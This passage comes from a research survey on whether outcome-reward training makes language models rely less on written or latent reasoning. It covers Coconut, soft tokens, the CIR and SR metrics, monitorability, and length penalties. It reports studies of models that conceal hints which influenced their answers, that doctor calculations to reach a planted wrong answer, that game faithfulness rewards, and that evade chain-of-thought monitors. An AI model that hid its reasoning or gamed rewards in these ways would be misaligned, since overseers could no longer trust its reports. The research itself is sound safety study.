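On GSM8K, the trend depended on the answer format. Jin and colleagues trained one Coconut model to choose between two answers to each problem and another to write the number itself. Over training, the share of answers changed by noise fell from 32% to 10% with two options, much as on ProsQA, but rose from 64% to 87% when the model had to write the number. Swapping vectors between questions produced the same opposite trends, so they don't depend on the use of random noise.

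Latent steps can therefore greatly affect the answer, but a model may stop using them if it finds an easier route to the right answer. Having only two answer options probably makes such shortcuts easier to find. Accuracy doesn't show whether a model uses its latent steps, since Coconut beat written reasoning on the two-option version (86.8% against 82.8%) but did worse on the open-ended one (35.6% against 44.6%). The models for the two versions also trained on differently worded problems, so the answer format may not be the only cause.

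Jin and colleagues reduced the loss of responsiveness by changing the training. They used a simple form of direct supervision, training each vector to predict the first token of the category that the removed step had reached. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats direct supervision of the vectors as infeasible. On a shortened training schedule, Jin and colleagues' change raised final responsiveness from 10% to 30% without lowering accuracy. That is still far below the responsiveness of written reasoning, and they tested the change only on ProsQA with GPT-2.

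### Making vectors trainable by outcome rewards

Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. A more direct test of incidental internalisation would be to make such vectors available to a model, reward only its final answer, and see whether it learns to use them, since it would have no written steps to imitate.

The first obstacle is that the question and the weights fully determine a hidden state, so every attempt at a question would contain the same latent reasoning and GRPO would have no differences to compare. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* adds that hidden states have no probabilities for GRPO to adjust.

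Butt and colleagues solved this with soft tokens and added noise. A soft token is a mixture of the input vectors (embeddings) of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 360 a probability of 0.7 and 350 a probability of 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the embedding of 360 plus 0.3 times that of 350. *LEPO* (2026) describes such mixtures as the most common form of latent reasoning. Butt and colleagues then add random noise:

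$$\tilde h_t=\sum_i p_{t-1,i}\,e_i+\sigma\,\epsilon_t$$

Here e_i is the embedding of token i, p its probability, ε a vector of standard Gaussian noise and σ the amount of noise. Let h be the mixture before the noise. The log-probability of the noisy vector is then

$$\log\pi(\tilde h_t)=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert\tilde h_t-h_t\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

The noise makes attempts differ, so training can shift the mixtures towards the noisy vectors that led to correct answers. The method needs no written solutions and works with hundreds of soft tokens.

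### What models learn from soft tokens

Butt and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With one attempt per question, soft tokens did about as well as ordinary ones. Llama 3B solved 77.2% of the GSM8K test problems after soft-token training on that dataset and 75.9% after ordinary training. With 32 attempts per question, it solved 97.9% of the problems at least once after soft-token training and 94.1% after ordinary training, compared with 96.8% before either kind of training. Soft-token training evidently preserved more variety in the model's attempts.

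All these figures come from tests in which the models wrote ordinary tokens. Even models trained with soft tokens generally did best when they reasoned in ordinary ones, so the reward had not made them depend on information that only a mixture of tokens can carry. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) likewise uses mixtures mainly to help a model explore during training, and returns to ordinary tokens afterwards.

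One possible explanation is that the mixtures were already close to words. Butt and colleagues sharpened the probabilities before mixing, which turns a 70/30 split into roughly 84/16. They also cite earlier work that found models given soft tokens relied mostly on the most probable word. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) adds randomness in a different way and reports better results than ordinary reinforcement learning, but notes that reasoning can degrade or become repetitive when a model receives unfamiliar mixtures.

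### Letting the reward decide how much to mix in

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, let training control how much the model uses its latent channel. At each reasoning step, the model samples an ordinary token with embedding ê and also computes a mixture h of all the token embeddings. A learnable gate combines the two into the next input:

$$e_{t+1}=a_t\,\hat e_{t+1}+\sqrt{1-a_t^2}\,\big(i_t\,h_{t+1}\big)$$

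Both a and i lie between 0 and 1, and a starts close to 1, so at first the model reads almost only its own words. If a is 0.99, the mixture has a weight of at most 0.14. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The weight available to the mixture, √(1 − a²), rose steadily in every run that Yue and colleagues tracked. This is the best sign in these experiments that outcome rewards can increase the use of a latent channel without training on written solutions. But they didn't report removing the mixture from a trained model to see whether its answers changed, and the experiments with Coconut show that vectors can be present without affecting the answers. The sampled words also remained in every input and formed readable text.

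The benefit was modest. On five science and mathematics tests, the average score was 61.7% rather than GRPO's 60.7% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 70.0% rather than 69.1% for one with 3 billion. The gain was larger on questions that required looking up facts, where the smaller model scored 33.7%, compared with 30.7% under the best ordinary reinforcement learning method.

Yue and colleagues also tried two versions without the gate. When they fed back raw hidden states, as Coconut does, the model produced nonsense and never earned a reward, so training couldn't improve the latent reasoning. When they used only the mixtures, the reward rose for a few hundred steps, then collapsed and recovered slowly. A model pretrained on words apparently needs something other than the reward to help it make sense of unfamiliar inputs before the reward can improve how it uses them.

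Several newer methods provide this through supervised training. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) first converts written solutions into a mixture of latent and written steps, leaving in text the steps that are important for tool use and auditing. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model when to use each mode. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trains its vectors so that a decoder can turn them back into text, and during reinforcement learning it rewards the coherence of that text as well as the answer.

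*LaDi-RL* (2026) also starts from written reasoning, which it compresses into a fixed block of vectors, and then gives this latent reasoning its own reward signal. For each question, the model samples several blocks and writes several answers from each. A block's reward is the average reward of its answers, while each answer is compared only with others from the same block. In GRPO, by contrast, the reasoning and the answer share one advantage. If the answers didn't depend on the block, every block would have the same expected reward, and training would not consistently favour any of them.

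## Whether dependence falls during outcome-reward training

Most reasoning models still reason in ordinary text rather than in dots or vectors. The disagreement about these models is over how much their answers depend on that text before and after outcome-reward training. Yu and colleagues measured both in their 40-task study, an ICML 2026 paper.

### Scoring what the text contributes

To calculate the Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), Yu and colleagues cut off a finished reasoning text after its first k tokens and make the model answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability that the model then gives to the answer it originally reached, and p_T the probability it gives to that answer after all T tokens. CIR averages the distance between the two over every cut-off point:

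$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Bernoulli(p) stands for a choice between two outcomes, here the original answer, with probability p, and anything else. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For probabilities p and q with mean m, it equals

$$H(m)-\tfrac12\big(H(p)+H(q)\big),\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

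It is 0 when p and q are equal and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

Suppose a model works out 12 × 34 in writing, and its probability for 408 rises as follows:

| Text kept | Probability of 408 | Divergence from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| First half | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| First three quarters | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| All of it | 0.9 | 0 |

CIR averages about 0.21 over these four points. If the probability were near 0.9 at all four points, CIR would be about 0, because cutting the text would not change the answer.

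The other score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether an outside reader could get the answer from the text. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the text and ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the original question and once without it. A response scores 1 if the two replies agree and 0 if they don't. The lines 12 × 30 = 360, 12 × 4 = 48 and 360 + 48 would score 1, because GPT-4o-mini can finish the sum without the question. A text that only states a plan to multiply the two numbers would probably score 0.

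SR is lenient because a text can skip steps and still lead the verifier to the same answer. But the choice of verifier hardly affects it, as scores from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini correlated at 0.97.

A text can have a high SR but a low CIR if the model writes a tidy derivation and ignores it. The reverse can happen if the model depends heavily on notes that nobody else can follow.

### Forty tasks before and after training

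The 40 tasks come from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can grade, and include small sudokus, matrix operations, ciphers and geometry. Yu and colleagues chose tasks that Qwen2.5-3B sometimes solved but could still improve on. The model has 3 billion parameters and had been trained to follow instructions, but not yet with RLVR. They trained it with GRPO, using 20,000 examples per task and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per response.

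CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17 tasks. Tasks with higher initial scores tended to have higher final scores, and this relationship was stronger for SR (a rank correlation of 0.62) than for CIR. Tasks that started low on both measures rarely improved.

Dependence did not reliably increase with accuracy. Across tasks, the gain in accuracy barely correlated with the change in CIR (0.17, which could easily be chance) but clearly correlated with the change in SR (0.57). Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements.

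The models' written reasoning makes these numbers easier to understand. On geometry problems, the trained model calculated slopes, wrote the equations of lines and found where they met. On a four-by-four sudoku, it restated the rules, wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers, and then gave an answer. Llama-3.2-3B, which Yu and colleagues trained on the same tasks, eventually answered one kind of number puzzle after writing only "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the instructions.

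Results varied with model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. With the 7-billion-parameter version, SR generally improved, but CIR stayed close to 0 on some tasks. The length term in GRPO doesn't seem to cause the uninformative reasoning, because the reasoning was just as uninformative when Yu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which omits that term, on five of the tasks.

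Competition mathematics gave the opposite result. On the hardest level of MATH, a standard set of competition problems, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome rewards can therefore make a model more dependent on its chain of thought, at least where working through the problem helps it a lot.

A higher score doesn't mean sounder reasoning, though. One of the problems asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The trained model describes this region as a triangle with base 6 and height 1.5, and gets an area of 4.5. The region is actually a square with diagonals of length 3, whose area is also 4.5.

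### The same tasks without written reasoning

Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with a prompt that made it answer immediately, keeping everything else the same. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that wrote out its reasoning finished on average 5 points behind the one that answered directly. On the other tasks, it finished 18 points ahead.

On the low-scoring tasks, then, the model gained nothing from being able to write a thousand tokens before answering. We would expect this from the policy-gradient argument when the text is poor.

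The direct answers came from separate models, so their accuracy doesn't show whether a model that kept writing out its reasoning had also learned to answer without it. Yu and colleagues also sorted the tasks by their final scores, so the 18-point difference shows that useful text and better learning went together, but not which led to the other.

### What a low score can mean

In long responses, CIR can be low even when the answer depends on the written reasoning, so a low score does not show that a model ignores its text. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens, finds the answer at token 100 and spends the rest checking it. If the probability of the answer is 0.1 before that point and 0.9 after it, CIR is only 0.04. If the model had found the answer at token 900, CIR would be 0.33, although the answer depends on written work in both cases.

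Responses of this kind are common in current reasoning models. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of the answer after each step of reasoning. In several families of reasoning models, this probability typically jumped to a high, stable level well before the reasoning ended, often in a single step. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened the text by up to 55% with a negligible effect on accuracy. Such a model could have a low CIR just because it checks its work at length.

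This probably doesn't explain most of the low scores in the 40-task study. If a text had derived the answer early on, the verifier could usually have followed the derivation and SR would have been high, but on many tasks both scores were low. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the shortest texts also had the lowest CIR (correlation 0.7), whereas long stretches of checking would have produced the opposite pattern.

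A more serious difficulty is that on many of these tasks, the model depended little on its chain of thought even before training. On eight tasks that Yu and colleagues studied more closely, CIR fell from about 0.1 to about 0.05. That decline is real, but it is weak evidence about models that already write pages of useful calculation when training begins.

The models were also small, and the training was short. One pass through 20,000 examples in batches of 128 takes about 156 batches, far fewer than the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In a longer run, the model might learn to answer without relying on its chain of thought, or learn to write a more useful one.

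### A few examples, or a second reward

On those eight tasks, the model had apparently never learned to write useful reasoning. To test this, Yu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning, but not the final answers, in worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini. They then applied reinforcement learning with the ordinary outcome reward. The figures below are approximate.

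| Worked solutions before RLVR | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets, so written reasoning could help on these tasks. Without the solutions, the model learned a mediocre direct method because its own attempts at reasoning were too poor for the reward to improve. Once it had a few dozen good examples, training with the same reward increased both its accuracy and its dependence on the written reasoning.

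This result suggests that how dependence changes during reinforcement learning is partly due to the text the model trained on beforehand. Large reasoning models often begin reinforcement learning after training on long worked solutions, so they are more like the model with 512 examples than the one with none.

Yu and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no worked solutions. They added a multiple of CIR or SR to the outcome reward:

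$$r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}$$

To save computation, they calculated CIR at only ten cut-off points. Rewarding either score generally raised the other as well, and final accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could raise SR just by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when they used a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question.

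A model can exploit a reward for CIR by giving its answer a low probability whenever the text stops early, even if it could have answered correctly. Some of the published responses also contain reasoning that looks more like filler than problem-solving. For example, when asked for the fewest swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate, a model trained with the CIR reward filled two lists with unexplained three-digit numbers and answered 557.

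*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a related failure with a reward for what it calls behavioural faithfulness. The model's behaviour depended mainly on whether reasoning was present, and much less on what it contained. A model could therefore receive the reward by relying on the presence of some text in that position, without relying more on its content, and faithfulness did not measurably improve. Repeated runs with the same accuracy reward differed more from each other than runs with different rewards did. Yu and colleagues confirmed with three further runs that the CIR reward leaves accuracy about the same, but the verifier was too resource-intensive for them to do this for SR.

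*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes structural changes to reinforcement learning that encourage the model to base its answer on the reasoning text instead of directly on the prompt. The paper describes this as a promising route to more faithful reasoning.

### Comparing models at different stages of training

Larger models provide some further evidence, although the comparisons are less controlled. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve open models by placing a plausible but flawed argument at the start of their reasoning. A response passes if the flawed argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer, and if the model explains any departure from an earlier conclusion. For two models, *RFEval* also compared versions from different stages of training.

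| Stage | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59% | 66% |
| After supervised fine-tuning (imitation of worked responses) | 60% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46% | 51% |

Adding reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned model lowered the score by 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo. This may not be the decline in dependence that some researchers expect, because most failures in the study came from incoherent responses, not from arguments that had no influence. A model fails the test if it notices the flaw in the inserted argument and returns to the right answer without saying so. It also fails if it openly corrects the flaw but ends up with its original conclusion, because the inserted argument then hasn't changed anything. Reinforcement learning could therefore lower the score just by making a model better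 at catching mistakes.

The version of MiMo trained only with reinforcement learning scored almost the same as the base model. The comparison is rough because fewer of that version's responses met the conditions for the test, but it suggests that outcome rewards don't lower the score in every training sequence.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (EMNLP 2025), Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues asked several models for an answer before they wrote any reasoning, then checked whether the answer changed afterwards. The questions were multiple-choice and mostly tested common sense or analytical reasoning, where chain of thought tends to help little.

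| Kind of model | Answers that changed after the CoT |
|---|---|
| Distilled (imitates the responses of a reasoning model) | 65% |
| Instruction-tuned (no reinforcement learning for reasoning) | 25% |
| Reasoning (reinforcement learning for reasoning) | 24% |

The distilled models clearly relied most on their written reasoning. Their confidence in the final answer often rose sharply near the end of the reasoning, sometimes only at the last step. The reasoning models changed their answers much less often than the distilled models, but when they did, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned models to be correcting a mistake.

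The distilled models may have needed the text simply because they had become worse at answering immediately. They started out much less certain than the instruction-tuned models, which often matched their final accuracy. The reasoning models changed their answers about as rarely as models that had never had this kind of reinforcement learning, so the figures don't indicate that it reduced their dependence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that both kinds often use the CoT post hoc on these tasks. The CoT may still affect a model without changing its answer. In QwQ-32B, one of the reasoning models, confidence shifted noticeably during the reasoning even when the answer stayed the same.

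*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using a different set of models. It measures how often individual steps are necessary for the answer, and finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning is the strongest predictor of necessary steps in its sample. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax scored 37% and one from the Qwen family 0%, although both use 10 billion parameters for each token. These models differ in much more than one stage of training, so comparing finished models from different companies can't settle what happens during training. The conclusion also depends on how the paper classifies the models. It counts the reasoning version of xAI's Grok-4, which scored only 1.4%, as not trained by reinforcement learning.

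### Monitorability over 800 training steps

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, also followed the same models through a training run, but used a different measure. They used GRPO to train two small models that already wrote long reasoning, Qwen3-4B and a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. Most of their tests add a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. Another model, the monitor, then reads the response and judges whether the hint influenced it.

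The monitorability score combines how often the monitor catches the influence with how often it avoids false alarms. Suppose a model chooses B in 10% of its responses without the hint and in 50% with it. About four fifths of the B answers in the hinted condition are then due to the hint:

$$R=\frac{0.5-0.1}{0.5}=0.8$$

If the monitor flags 40% of those B answers, its rate of detection is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If it also correctly leaves alone 95% of the responses without a hint and 90% of those that ignored the hint, the score is

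$$0.5\times\sqrt{0.95\times 0.90}\approx 0.46$$

Training rewarded correct answers and gave a small bonus for the right format, with no reward term for hints or the monitor. Monitorability still rose, mostly in the first 300 steps. The figures below are averages over both models and several kinds of test.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
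| All domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The difference between the early and late gains is partly due to how they are measured. The early gain uses the best score in the first 300 steps, which tends to be raised by luck, and the late gain is measured from that peak. Still, the pattern appeared in most of the tests, and earlier research had found it too.

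The training data made a large difference. Training on science questions reduced Qwen3-4B's monitorability slightly on science questions and considerably on code. Instruction-following data (requests with constraints that a program can check) helped most consistently. Both models reached their highest scores when Xiong and colleagues trained them for 600 steps on all the other data and then for 600 on instruction-following data alone, although these runs were 50% longer than the others.

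Scores were also lower after training on harder problems. The smaller model averaged 0.21 after training on hard mathematics problems, 0.36 after medium ones and 0.39 after easy ones. This seems to be only weak evidence against the argument that hard problems preserve dependence on the text, because the model rarely solved the hard problems and learned little from them. The score also measures whether the model mentions hints rather than whether it needs its text.

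### Attention to the prompt

Xiong and colleagues examined two possible sources of the gains. One was entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. When versions of a model had lower entropy, they usually had higher monitorability; for the smaller model, the correlation on medical questions was about −0.82. Training may therefore have made the reasoning easier to monitor by narrowing it to fewer patterns.

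The other was attention, measured by dividing each response into prompt, reasoning and answer and averaging how strongly the tokens of one part attended to those of another. Monitorability was higher in versions whose reasoning and answers attended more to the prompt, and tended to be lower where answers attended more to the reasoning. This evidence suggests that models became easier to monitor without relying more on what they had written.

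They warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability. The hints are in the prompt, so a model that pays close attention to the prompt is more likely to mention them, even if its answer does not depend on the reasoning.

However, attention averaged over every head and layer is a crude measure of what influences an answer, and a more direct test gave a less worrying result. Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, versions with higher monitorability also followed the altered reasoning more closely on most tasks. For the smaller model, this held in mathematics but varied in other domains. The evidence that monitorability rose without more reliance on the text therefore comes mainly from the attention data, and the interventions support it only partly, and only for the smaller model.

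### Why disclosure is not dependence

Tests with hints measure disclosure, meaning whether the reasoning acknowledges something that influenced the answer. A model can depend on its reasoning without disclosing such an influence, as the model in the loan-approval experiment did.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that when a hint changed a distilled model's answer, the model's confidence in the hinted option often rose step by step during reasoning that never acknowledged the hint. On graduate-level science questions, QwQ-32B sometimes acknowledged the hint, but its confidence was high from the start and barely changed. A monitor would learn more from QwQ's text in those cases, even though the text had less effect on the answer.

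Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence in 59% of the cases where the hint affected its answer, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. This is a large improvement in disclosure, but it doesn't establish that R1's answers depend more on its chain of thought.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) examined disclosure during training. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), it found that outcome-based reinforcement learning at first made models more faithful by this measure, but the improvement levelled off well before faithfulness was complete. Xiong and colleagues cite the same result as a precedent for their own. Such a plateau could occur whether dependence on the text was rising,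 falling or staying the same.

In a case study of the open model OLMo-3, disclosure and the effect of reasoning changed separately. Arav Dhoot tested four published versions from successive stages of training on 100 exam questions that the model could usually answer, adding a block of metadata that listed a wrong answer. The unreliable base model followed the wrong answer in about one response in ten. After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed it nearly twice as often, but concealed its influence in only 43% of those cases. After the next stage, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, concealment rose above 50%, and the model often altered a constant or dropped a minus sign to make its calculation reach the wrong answer.

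RLVR, the last training stage, slightly reduced how often the model followed the planted answer and left concealment roughly unchanged. It had a larger effect on what writing out the reasoning did. Dhoot compared normal responses with immediate answers and found that reasoning made the model slightly more likely to follow the planted answer after DPO (+0.02) but less likely after RLVR (−0.13). The written reasoning therefore seems to have gained influence over the answer, while the model became no more open about the hint.

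The evidence comes from one series of models and one type of hint, and a language model helped to classify the responses. It still shows how easily the effect of one training stage could be mistaken for that of another. Someone who compared only the fine-tuned and final versions would see more concealment and might attribute the increase to RLVR, although it appeared during DPO. DPO may also account for part of the drop that Han and colleagues measured in Olmo.

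Evidence from the largest current models is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. The decrease could also be due to Astra's reported looped design rather than outcome rewards.

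## Whether rewarding short reasoning moves it inside the model

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so many training methods reward the model for keeping it short as well as for its answer. A model that no longer needs to write out a step then gains by omitting it, whereas under a pure outcome reward it would gain nothing.

### The price of a step

The simplest version subtracts a fixed price λ for every token:

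$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-\lambda\,|y|$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose the model is right with probability p₁ when it writes a step of n tokens and p₀ when it leaves the step out, and the rest of the response has m tokens either way. The expected rewards are p₁ − λ(m + n) and p₀ − λm, so the model gains by dropping the step when

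$$p_1-p_0<\lambda n$$

At λ = 0.0001, a 200-token step has to add at least 2 percentage points to accuracy to be worth writing, while a 10-token line such as 12 × 30 = 360 has to add only 0.1 points.

GRPO can penalise length much more heavily than this on questions that a model nearly always gets right. Suppose all 16 responses are correct, and 15 are equally long but one is shorter because it leaves out a step. Its reward is only slightly higher than the others', but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference. The short response gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26, however small λ is.

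Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can train out a reasoning step even when its accuracy gain outweighs its length penalty. Suppose a 200-token step raises accuracy from 95% to 100%, and half of the 16 responses in each group include it. At λ = 0.0001 per token, the step adds 0.05 to the expected reward through accuracy and subtracts 0.02 through length, so the expected reward favours keeping it. But in about two thirds of groups every answer is correct, and the division then gives each response without the step an advantage of +1 and each response with it −1. Wrong answers in the remaining groups favour the step, but responses without it still have an average advantage of about +0.6. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so it favours the step whenever the expected accuracy gain exceeds the length penalty.

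### Internalised, redundant or lost

A penalty on each token could act as an unplanned version of stepwise internalisation. At first, a model that leaves out the intermediate result 360 usually gets 12 × 34 wrong, so the reward favours writing that line. Some responses omit it anyway, and rewarding those that still reach 408 makes the model better at finding the answer without it. Once the reward gained from the line's effect on accuracy is smaller than the penalty for its tokens, training removes the line, and the same process applies to the next one.

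Rewarding short reasoning moves it inside the model only if the model gets better at answering without the written steps. As long as a step adds more to the reward than the length penalty takes away, training generally discourages responses that omit it, and the model needs those responses to practise working without the step.

A penalty on length may also remove only redundant text. A model that works out 408 and then spends 200 tokens checking it can drop the check without computing anything new in its activations. The response becomes shorter and equally accurate, and the answer still depends on the intermediate results 360 and 48 as much as it did before. Someone who measured only length and accuracy couldn't distinguish this from internalisation.

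If the length penalty is too high, the model gives up accuracy to shorten its responses. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a run with Llama-3.2-1B and a penalty of λ = 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, the average response to a GSM8K problem had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward on these problems still rose from 0.15 to 0.21, because saving 49 tokens added 0.245 and the loss of accuracy subtracted only 0.183. The model evidently hadn't internalised most of the reasoning steps it dropped. It also had little time to do so, since its responses shrank by about one token per update, while the schedule of Deng, Choi and Shieber allowed nearly 400 updates for each token removed.

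### Three ways to set the price

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained the same models with three other methods of rewarding short reasoning: ThinkPrune, L1 and a group length reward.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, set a hard limit of L tokens and discard everything beyond it before a program checks the answer:

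$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}(\mathrm{clip}(y,L))]$$

A response within the length limit L is not penalised for its length, but one that exceeds L before giving its answer gets a reward of 0. The prompt also includes the limit. To protect accuracy, Hou and colleagues lower L in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. Each new round starts from a version of the model whose accuracy on older competition problems is at most 10% below the original model's. If several versions qualify, they use the one with the shortest responses.

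Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length b in the prompt, in the form "Think for b tokens", and draw b at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward is

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha\,\big|\,b-|y|\,\big|$$

with α = 0.0003. A response that is 200 tokens too long loses 0.06, and so does one that is 200 tokens too short. Below the target, then, dropping a step lowers the reward, and a model that already has its answer gains by padding. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum and gives correct responses more reward for staying below it.

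The team behind the Kimi models compares each response with the others to the same question. If the shortest has n_min tokens and the longest n_max, response i has a length score of

$$s_i=0.5-\frac{|y_i|-n_{\min}}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}}$$

A correct response receives a reward of 1 + βs, where β sets the strength of the pressure. A wrong one receives β times the lower of s and 0, so it never gets a positive reward for being short. In a group whose lengths span 2,000 tokens, 200 extra tokens reduce a correct response's reward by 0.1β, but if the lengths span only 400 tokens, the reduction is 0.5β. The penalty per token therefore rises as the responses become more alike in length, whereas ThinkPrune's pressure stops once every response fits within the token limit.

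### What models cut first

ThinkPrune lowered the limit on response length in three rounds. Responses became much shorter with little loss of accuracy, on average across four sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
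| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The first model had only been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses, and reinforcement learning tends to improve such models anyway. Its accuracy may therefore have held steady because a gain from the training offset a loss from the shorter text. The other two models had already been through reinforcement learning, and both lost some accuracy.

Hou and colleagues counted certain words in the first model's responses to see what the shorter responses left out. Expressions of hesitation and self-correction became much rarer, expressions of checking slightly rarer, and words associated with calculation slightly more common. They conclude that the model kept its core reasoning and skipped peripheral steps. But these are frequencies per 1,000 tokens, and the responses were less than half as long as before, so the model must also have written fewer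 calculations in total. Many of the omitted calculations were probably repeats, because the original model often worked through the same thing several times.

After training with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the first model still wrote at length on hard problems, averaging 5,631 tokens on AIME 2024 when Hou and colleagues allowed 32,768 in testing. QwQ-32B kept most of its accuracy on AIME 2024 while its average length fell from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000, then lost accuracy sharply as training shortened its responses further. This is what one would expect if training first removed redundant text and then removed steps that the model still needed.

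Experiments with other methods also suggest that the text removed was mostly redundant. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that its length penalty mainly reduced repeated checking and text written after the model had reached the correct answer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that, in three models trained with several kinds of length control, accuracy rose with length up to an intermediate value, then levelled off or declined.

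The results for L1 are harder to interpret. L1-Max solved 46.2% of competition problems with responses averaging a little over 700 tokens, while a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size solved 41.0%. If L1-Max gets more right with the same number of tokens, it may be choosing better steps, or it may be doing more work in each forward pass. Relative to their length, the short responses also contained about half as many self-correction and verification words as responses of around 4,000 tokens.

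*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that models trained with a length penalty skipped the thinking section on questions simple enough to answer correctly without it. A model that skips this section can still write out steps in the reply after it, so skipping it doesn't prove that the model found the answer in one forward pass. The model may also have been able to answer such questions directly before the training.

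### Faithfulness in fifteen settings

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Adding ThinkPrune and the group length reward gives five settings per model and fifteen in all.

Their measure of faithfulness asks whether the CoT helps an outsider predict what the model will do. A second language model sees one question and the first model's answer to it, and then predicts the first model's answer to a related question. For instance, it might learn that the model judged one patient not to have diabetes, and have to predict the verdict on a patient who differs only in genetic risk. If the predictions are right with probability a₀ without the CoT and a₁ with it, the score is

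$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

For Olmo before length training, the CoT raised the accuracy of the predictions from 64.2% to 77.9%, which gives a score of 13.7 / 35.8, or 38%. The scores below are averages over seven tasks, most of which involve predicting something about a person from a short description.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before length training | 32.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
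| ThinkPrune | 29.0% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| Group length reward | 23.0% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 24.6% | 30.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 24.3% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
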